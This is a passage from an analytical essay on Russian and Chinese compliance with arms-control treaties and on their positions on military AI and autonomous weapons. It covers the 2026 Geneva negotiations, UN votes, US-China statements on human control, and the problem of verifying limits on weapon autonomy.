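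Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, count the Krasnoyarsk radar among the violations that Washington ignored or tolerated. Michaela Dodge now argues against AI arms control. The charge doesn't fit this case well, because Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until Moscow had dealt with the radar.

### The missile that ended a treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side watching. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

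In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had used the treaty's testing rules to develop it. The treaty let Russia test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

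Russia at first denied that any such missile existed, then displayed it and said its range was 480 km. NATO members jointly declared Russia in violation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the following August. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian source said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If that distance is right, the American accusation was correct.

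Russia had complaints of its own, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States denied this, but it test-fired a Tomahawk on land from a launcher of the same family about two weeks after the treaty ended.

American officials dated the first tests of the banned 9M729 to about 2008, after the inspections had stopped. Inspectors might have missed it anyway, since they visited declared missile sites and a cruise missile is easy to hide. Still, Russia had destroyed its earlier missiles while inspectors were watching.

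### New START and the warhead count

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the two sides checked the count. Each declared its totals twice a year. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted for themselves, up to ten times a year. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so a random count was the best deterrent to a false declaration.

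New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and NATO were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Moscow stopped sending data but promised to respect the treaty's limits. Washington called the suspension legally invalid, found Russia in violation of the inspection and data rules, and withheld its own data in response.

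Russia seems to have mostly kept to New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Its last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549, according to the Arms Control Association. The American assessment for 2023, quoted by Lawfare, was that Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit. For 2024, the State Department had high confidence that there had been no large-scale breach, but thought Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. It did not judge that Russia's non-compliance threatened American security.

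Even with 1,550 warheads, Russia had a reason to cheat, because it could have added many more. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that it could put about 400 more warheads on its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 on its submarines. Russia left that capacity unused during a war with a country that the United States was arming.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, and on 11 February Russian officials said Russia would abide by the limits on that condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Donald Trump wanted a new treaty instead, preferably one that included China. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, reports that Putin repeated the offer at a summit in Shenzhen in November and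 that Trump turned it down.

Russia also stopped carrying out the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks and artillery, in 2007 and formally left it in November 2023. Because Russia did so openly, other governments could respond, and the United States suspended its own obligations a month later.

### Nuclear tests too small to identify

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. It relied on seismic readings, but American analysts had misjudged how well the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the readings were consistent with Soviet compliance.

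The current dispute is about very small nuclear explosions, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans along with all larger ones. The U.S. Department of State has assessed that since 1996 Russia has carried out tests that briefly set off a self-sustaining chain reaction, without giving the notice that the 1974 treaty requires. The department has not published its evidence.

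In February 2026 the State Department's Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China allegedly muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). American officials estimated the blast's force at about 10 tons of TNT. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

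Independent evidence neither confirms nor disproves the charge. CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to enforce the ban, reported that its sensors picked up two tiny seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its network can reliably identify explosions of 500 tonnes or more, and these were far smaller. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places both events well over 100 km from China's Lop Nur test site. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. PISM (2026), a Polish institute, notes that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory.

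The treaty allows on-site inspections that could examine such a charge, but only once it is in force. Nine more countries must ratify it first, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In October 2026 CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. Chinese officials denied proposing the visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

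### China's short record

China has never joined an agreement that limits strategic nuclear arms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, but as one of five recognised nuclear powers, so the treaty does not cap its arsenal. The NPT mainly requires China to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help other countries get nuclear weapons.

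Before China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, according to American officials. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The American government concluded that it could not show China's leaders had approved the sale. In May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear plants that international inspectors could not visit. Help on the scale of the early 1980s seems to have stopped, though China kept selling Pakistan power reactors under a disputed exemption.

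China did worse on missile exports. In the early 1990s it promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict such sales. The United States then imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for sending missile parts to Pakistan. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but the United States kept accusing Chinese suppliers of selling parts to Iran and others. These promises were political commitments, and nobody inspected China's compliance. Beijing may have ordered some of the sales and merely failed to stop others, and the public evidence often doesn't show which.

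The best example of China accepting limits on its own forces is a 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. It caps troops and weapons within 100 km of their shared borders, and the parties inspect each other. No government has publicly accused China of a serious breach. But the agreement limits forces facing friendly neighbours, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat a limit that favoured the United States.

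In 2026 China refused to discuss nuclear limits. Report.az's *China refuses nuclear arms dialogue with US, says Thomas DiNanno* (2026) quotes DiNanno telling senators in March that the Chinese "refused to do it". According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, said in April that Beijing had "no interest" in the talks Washington proposed and called them an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament to other countries.

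This softened a little at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, where Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date or limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it negotiates.

Beijing has a serious reason for refusing. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving an attack, and declaring where they are would help an enemy target them. Its stockpile is also small, at about 600 warheads against 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia, according to Portal Obronny. This argument will weaken as the arsenal grows, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has volunteered some information.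 The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Beijing warned other countries before test-firing long-range missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

### Value, checking and outcome

The table compares these agreements with the biological and chemical conventions. The third column is a rough judgement of how much what each agreement banned or limited was worth to Russia or China.

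| Agreement | How others could check it | Military value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspectors | Doubtful, though Soviet leaders invested heavily | The Soviet Union broke it in secret; Washington says Russia still does |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | High | Moscow broke it with one radar, then removed the radar; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
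| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Seismic sensors, with on-site measurement from 1990 | Moderate | No proven breach of the 150-kiloton cap; Washington says Russia failed to announce small tests |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors until 2001, then intelligence | High | Both sides destroyed their missiles; Russia later built a banned one; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (China joined in 1992) | Inspectors in states without nuclear weapons | Low for China, which kept its own arsenal | Early lapses over Pakistan, then apparent improvement |
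| China's missile-export promises, 1990s and 2000 | American intelligence only | Low for China's own defence | Repeated American accusations and sanctions |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Inspectors at declared sites | Low | Russia destroyed its declared stocks, but almost certainly used an undeclared nerve agent |
| CTBT, 1996 (not in force) | Worldwide sensors, no inspections yet | Moderate | Washington accuses Russia and China; nobody has confirmed either charge |
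| New START, 2010 | Inspectors until 2020, data until 2023, then intelligence | High | Russia refused inspections but roughly kept the warhead limit; expired in 2026 |

New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, held better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned weapons of doubtful use. This suggests that Moscow did not simply cheat on whatever mattered most. Its secret violations mostly involved things that outsiders could not easily see. The exception is the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the United States found while it was still under construction.

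Under nuclear limits, each side could cheat a little without changing the balance, because the other still had enough warheads to destroy it. An AI treaty might lack this advantage, because a small secret lead in AI could be worth much more than 50 extra warheads.

### American withdrawals

Moscow and Beijing have their own reasons to doubt that a deal with Washington would last. The United States quit the ABM Treaty in 2002 and later left the INF and Open Skies treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and then called for a return to talks.

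The American withdrawal from the ABM treaty probably mattered most to Moscow. Putin has presented Russia's newer nuclear weapons, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as answers to American missile defences. According to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the treaty's end, claiming that the United States wanted to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, objects to negotiating on the weapons that worry Americans while Washington ignores Russia's concerns.

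Beijing complains about double standards and unilateralism. Li Chijiang, its disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee in October that the country with the largest arsenal should make drastic cuts, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He presumably meant the United States, though Russia's stockpile is larger. China's suspicion about nuclear testing is also understandable. Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he accused China.

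Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, puts most of the blame on Moscow and Beijing, saying they turned down American offers of restraint on missile defence, conventional forces in Europe and other subjects they had complained about. That seems a fair account of recent years, when Russia blocked inspections and China avoided talks, but it doesn't address the worry about withdrawal.

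Withdrawing from a treaty with notice is lawful, unlike secretly breaking it, but a partner that has destroyed its weapons may not care much about the difference. The claim that the United States would keep an AI treaty is therefore only partly right. It would probably not cheat in secret on the scale of Biopreparat, but a new president might withdraw.

### Do states only sign what suits them?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it moved states far from what they would otherwise have done. The deeper an agreement is, the more a state gains by cheating, and the more punishment is needed to prevent cheating. A good record of compliance with shallow treaties therefore can't show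 that states would comply with a deep one.

Cold War nuclear agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much, according to the Congressional Research Service. George W. Bush meant to cut American warheads without a treaty, and put the cuts into one in 2002 only because Russia insisted. Russia's destruction of its old nerve gas was similar.

The INF Treaty fits this pattern less well. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including SS-20s that it had only recently deployed. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the deal, but a different Soviet leader might have kept the missiles.

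Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested the selection argument on the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Simply comparing members with non-members can't show the treaty's effect, because countries that never wanted the bomb were more likely to join. So they used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to accept such commitments, and adjusted the comparison for that. Members were still much less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

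The estimate could miss factors such as a private American promise of protection. It also mostly concerns countries without nuclear weapons, which accept inspections under the NPT and can face sanctions for cheating. The result is good evidence that a treaty can change what governments do, but much weaker evidence about Russia or China, whose arsenals the NPT does not limit.

China has refused nuclear limits year after year, which suggests that it thinks a treaty with inspections would constrain it. If it had planned to sign and cheat, it would have had little reason to refuse, since it could have accepted a ceiling and hidden the extra warheads. Its promises on missile exports, which were not subject to inspections, were much easier to make and, if the American accusations are right, to break.

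## What have Russia and China built, signed and refused on military AI?

Russia and China have signed no binding limit on military AI, partly because none has been completed. Russia has worked hard to prevent one. China says it wants a treaty eventually, but the ban it proposes would cover hardly any weapons an army would want. The United States has resisted binding rules too, and in 2025 it voted with Russia against three UN resolutions on military AI.

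A treaty would have to limit weapons at very different stages of development. Russia uses drones with some autonomy against Ukraine, while China has shown its most autonomous systems only in tests and company demonstrations.

### Russian drones in Ukraine

Radio jamming is a major reason armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera over a radio link, and a jammer near the target can cut that link in the last few hundred metres. With onboard software, the pilot still chooses the target by marking it on the screen, but the drone then keeps itself pointed at the target until impact, even if the link fails.

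A more advanced program searches an area and picks the target itself, by comparing camera images with the types of vehicle it was trained to recognise. A drone that does this is an autonomous weapon. Both programs can use the same camera and computer.

Most of the public evidence concerns drones whose targets people still choose. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, says that machine vision helps Russian drones navigate and recognise targets, but a human commander makes the final decision to attack. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack.

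There are also signs that some Russian drones choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia's V2U attack drone could search for and select targets without a pilot, using an Nvidia computer module on a Chinese-made board. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound dangerous, and a module that can run such software does not prove that Russian troops let the drone choose its targets. Activists at the November 2026 talks in Geneva said that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widespread, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That seems roughly consistent with the public evidence.

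Russia also counters jamming without autonomy. Some of its drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot disrupt, so the pilot stays in control until the drone hits.

### Chinese swarms, software and language models

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no battlefield record. The Chinese systems used in combat have been exports. Chinese armed drones have reached more than a dozen conflict zones, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), but they are essentially remote-controlled aircraft with autonomy for navigation and basic targeting.

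Decision software is harder to observe. The same article reports that the Chinese army has quickly adopted commercial AI in its command networks and in tools that combine data from many sensors. Some programmes reportedly leave the final decision to fire with a person. China publishes very little about how it tests such software or reviews it for legality, so outsiders can't tell how closely officers check its recommendations.

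The most striking Chinese system, a drone swarm called Atlas, is still at the demonstration stage. In March 2026 its maker, the state-owned arms company China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, showed one operator directing up to 96 fixed-wing drones. The company claims that the drones can tell targets apart, divide the work among themselves and strike precisely. But it chose the conditions of the demonstration, and combat would be much harder. The GJ-11, a stealth drone meant to fly alongside crewed aircraft, is further along and has reached operational testing.

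If Atlas works as advertised, it shows how little the phrase "human control" may mean. If all 96 drones attacked within a minute, an operator would have about 0.6 seconds to check each target. The operator could still call off the whole attack, so China could truthfully say that a human was in control.

The Chinese army has also sought to buy language models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had found a dozen tenders from army bodies that year mentioning DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. It also reported that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that February that used DeepSeek's technology. A tender shows what an army wants to buy, but not whether the product works or which units use it. Chinese doctrine on "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up decisions at every level, is even weaker evidence because it describes an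 ambition.

### Russia's case against new rules

Russia accepts that people must be accountable for the use of lethal force, but says each sovereign state should decide the "forms and methods" of human control for itself. It argues that "meaningful human control", the phrase many governments want in a treaty, has no basis in existing law. Russia maintains that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, because those laws forbid attacks on civilians and require states to review new weapons, whatever the technology.

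Russia's own list of suitable precautions is quite sensible. It includes limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, realistic testing, operator training and a way to switch the weapon off. A treaty would probably require much the same, but Russia wants to choose among these measures itself and does not want other states to set a common standard.

Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could protect civilians, since machines don't get tired or frightened and can combine data from several sensors. Its conduct in Ukraine gives little support to this. The first of the two Lieber articles reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than the year before. It also describes Russian pilots deliberately hunting civilians with cable-guided drones, over which they have full control. A treaty that only required human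 control would not prevent such attacks, but Russia's record also undermines its claim that existing law and national discipline are enough.

In Geneva, Russia has often fought over procedure as well as substance. It kept the CCW's expert group from meeting formally in March 2022, and that July it still refused to accept that autonomous weapons needed new rules, as Acheson (2022) recorded in *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. (Ray Acheson works for a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a ban.) Yet Russia insists that these talks belong in the CCW, where it has a veto, and calls moving them elsewhere "counterproductive".

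### What the United States and Russia cut in September 2026

The expert group spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement. Its members disagreed mainly over how to describe the human role. The chairman's 2025 draft required "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain, Germany, Brazil and Australia supported this wording, Austria and Belgium preferred stronger wording, and Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

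The group finished early on 5 September 2026, after a last day on which American and Russian diplomats cut the text heavily. The Washington Post reconstructed the session from documents and three people who knew about it. According to its account, relayed in Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, the two delegations worked on the changes in private for about 15 hours. Each brought about ten lawyers, far more than other delegations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the deletions included a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

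Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, lists most of the other cuts. The final version has no references to:

- the design and development of weapons;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- ethical considerations;
- any international law other than the laws of war.

Several of these words would have had practical consequences. A traceability requirement, for example, would let investigators reconstruct why a weapon attacked a particular house. Without the references to design and development, the text deals mainly with how armies use weapons they have already bought.

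The text still describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that the laws of war require human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with those laws. Human Rights Watch thought this was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

The American position was rather odd, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions similar to several of the deleted ones. Donald Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, so Washington may not have wanted to make international commitments on rules it was reconsidering. These details come from 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on the Post's story. Xinhua publicised what the Americans and Russians had done but left out what the Chinese delegation had wanted.

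### How the November conference ended

By the autumn most governments wanted a treaty. In October 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews. The 128 members of the CCW then met in Geneva for a review conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November. They had to decide what should follow the expert group, which had finished its three-year task.

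Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the talks in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Russia had used similar objections to hold up meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian complaints about procedure caused several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

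*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. It is a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol, a separate agreement attached to the CCW, by 2028. By Thursday evening, the important parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon, the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term whose meaning was unclear.

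The supporters then gave way in stages. Their "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument without that presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. the states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions.

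The expert group now has until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding agreement was still possible. But any member can block one, because the group again has to work by consensus.

The sources disagree about how much to blame the United States. The News International groups it with Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments, and Løvold thinks that both Washington and Moscow got what they wanted. But according to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had dragged out the talks in bad faith while the United States looked for wording that everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, because the United States did not want a binding treaty but was willing to settle for a vague text, while Russia resisted even some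 vague texts. The United States also suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate, which Human Rights Watch rejected.

According to RBC-Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Some delegates shared Russia's view that the existing laws of war are sufficient.

Russia's behaviour, like China's refusal of nuclear limits, does not fit the idea that a state will sign anything and then cheat. Russian diplomats stayed up until half past three in the morning to remove one verb. They may have been protecting their freedom to act, or only their veto. The Soviet Union did sign the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its biological weapons programme, but here Russia seems to think that even an agreement without inspectors would work against its interests.

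### The weapons China would ban

China has a more accommodating position, at least on paper. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which a treaty should ban, and acceptable ones, which each country should regulate for itself. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It is lethal, with a sufficient payload to kill.
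2. No human intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five. When Canada questioned the list in July 2022, China insisted that the features "must be taken together", according to Acheson.

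Hardly any weapon qualifies. An anti-personnel landmine meets the first four conditions reasonably well, since it kills whoever steps on it and nobody supervises it, but it fails the fifth because it does not learn. A drone that hunts for tanks after losing its radio link fails the fourth condition because it looks specifically for tanks, and probably the fifth because its software does not change in flight. Atlas does not qualify because it has an operator. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth condition alone limits the ban to weapons that no army could lawfully use as designed.

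The other half of China's proposal sets a strict test for acceptable weapons. They must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". The tank-hunting drone without a radio link would fail that test too, so it would be neither unacceptable nor acceptable. The paper does not explain what should happen to it. Since each country would choose its own measures for weapons outside the ban, the drone's owner would probably decide how to treat it.

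China has reasons for drawing the line here. The paper warns that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence and peaceful uses of the technology, and it treats autonomy in navigation or reconnaissance as harmless. Some Chinese delegates don't consider the definition narrow, because they expect advanced countries, especially the United States, to be able to build weapons with no human oversight soon. But as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points out, it is also very easy for China to propose a ban that leaves out almost everything it is developing.

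Beijing supports a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. China's *Working paper* (2025) describes the CCW as the most appropriate forum and calls for a balance between military security and humanitarian concerns. Beijing's conditions will not be met as long as Russia and the United States disagree with the majority in the CCW.

This makes it hard to interpret the reports from November 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of The Guardian, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, along with Iran, Ukraine and many European countries. That would put China closer to the majority than the United States was. But the summary does not distinguish supporters from states that were only open to a protocol, or show that China had given up its five conditions. China also risked little by being open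 to a protocol, because Russia was almost certain to object.

### Votes at the UN and summits on responsible AI

Votes on General Assembly resolutions show which states are willing to oppose a rule publicly, though the resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states voted in the First Committee for completing the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained.

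The First Committee also voted in 2025 on military AI more broadly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a resolution setting up three days of talks received 166 votes, with five abstentions and five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had supported a similar text the year before but called this one a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The United States and Russia also opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

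At the talks in Geneva in June 2026, many participants wanted people, not machines, to make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, but the participants reached no consensus.

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, partly to discuss more than autonomous weapons. The organisers left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security (2026). The summits' declarations are political commitments, and support for them has fallen. China endorsed the one from The Hague in 2023 but not the one from Seoul in 2024, which the United States and more than 60 other states signed, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At A Coruña in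 Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but neither the United States nor China, according to Capacity. Kenya plans to host a fourth summit in April 2027.

| Occasion | Support | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states | Not invited | Endorsed | Endorsed |
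| Summit in Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states | Not invited | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Three states against | Against | Not against | Not against |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 for | Against | Abstained | Against |
| UN committee vote on military AI, 2025 | 166 for, 5 against | Against | Not against | Against |
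| Summit in A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 states | Not invited | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China has usually avoided voting no, and its record is somewhat better than Russia's, but by 2026 it had stopped signing even non-binding declarations. The United States has changed its position more than either country, from signing in Seoul to voting with Russia.

### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed

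The clearest promise on military AI between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The promise covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems a president relies on to know whether an attack is under way. It is not legally binding and includes no way to verify compliance. Russia has resisted similar language in international forums.

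In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two sides planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel doesn't limit any weapons, though it might keep an accident involving one from leading to war. Trump also said that the United States was not "putting on brakes".

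On 19 November, as the Geneva conference was collapsing, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him a little later making the weaker statement that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

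The Chinese account does not go as far. In Xinhua's version, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military action or an agreement about it. Rediff (2026) reported both versions without trying to reconcile them. Bessent may have accurately summarised a private conversation, with Beijing choosing to publish only the general principle, or he may have turned that principle into a military promise.

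No public text settles the question. As of 20 November, the United States had not published its own account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that eight days later neither government had explained how the understanding would work. RBC-Ukraine reported that American diplomats told the Geneva conference that the leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but the diplomats still refused a binding treaty.

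Bessent's own phrases would lead to very different rules. If people had to take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, someone would have to approve each of the 96 targets in an Atlas attack. If they had to take part only in launching a "major" operation, one general could order an invasion and leave every later choice of target to machines. Hardly any government plans to let software start a war by itself, so the weaker promise would be easy to keep and would change very little.

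Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen the same day for the three-way meeting on nuclear risks. Neither the American nor the Chinese account of the understanding on AI mentions a promise from him.

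## Can inspectors tell whether a weapon obeys limits on autonomy?

Suppose Washington, Beijing and Moscow signed a treaty to keep humans involved in military decisions, with one rule: no drone may attack a person unless an operator has approved that attack. This rule is stricter than anything diplomats have negotiated in Geneva, but it is also clearer, so if inspectors cannot check it, they will struggle to check a vaguer one. Now suppose an international inspector visits an army unit that has 200 small attack drones.

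### What the inspector can see

An inspector can't tell from a drone's airframe or camera whether it obeys limits on autonomy. Bomb racks or a gun show that the drone is armed, but the treaty allows armed drones. A human operator and a target-recognition program can use the same pictures from the camera.

Inspectors can learn a little more from the radio. Gubrud (2014) points out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a drone with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is presumably meant to act alone. But a drone with a radio may be able to operate without it. Inspectors also have to check for a cable, since some Russian drones receive their pilot's commands through optical fibre.

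The processor is the best physical clue. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification*, a 2021 paper from a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that large autonomous drones would need special AI chips to react fast enough. If an inspector found only an ordinary processor in a large drone, that would be fairly good evidence that it needed a pilot. Small drones may be able to operate autonomously without special chips, though. Finding an AI chip proves little, because a drone whose pilot picks every target may use one to stay on course for the last few hundred metres.

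Inspectors would be left with the software, which armies would probably refuse to let a foreigner read. Reading it might not help, because much of a modern target-recognition program consists of numbers that the computer adjusted during training, and even skilled engineers often can't work out from them what the program will do. The drone could also have a second, hidden mode. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that converting a remotely controlled weapon could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that no such option exists.

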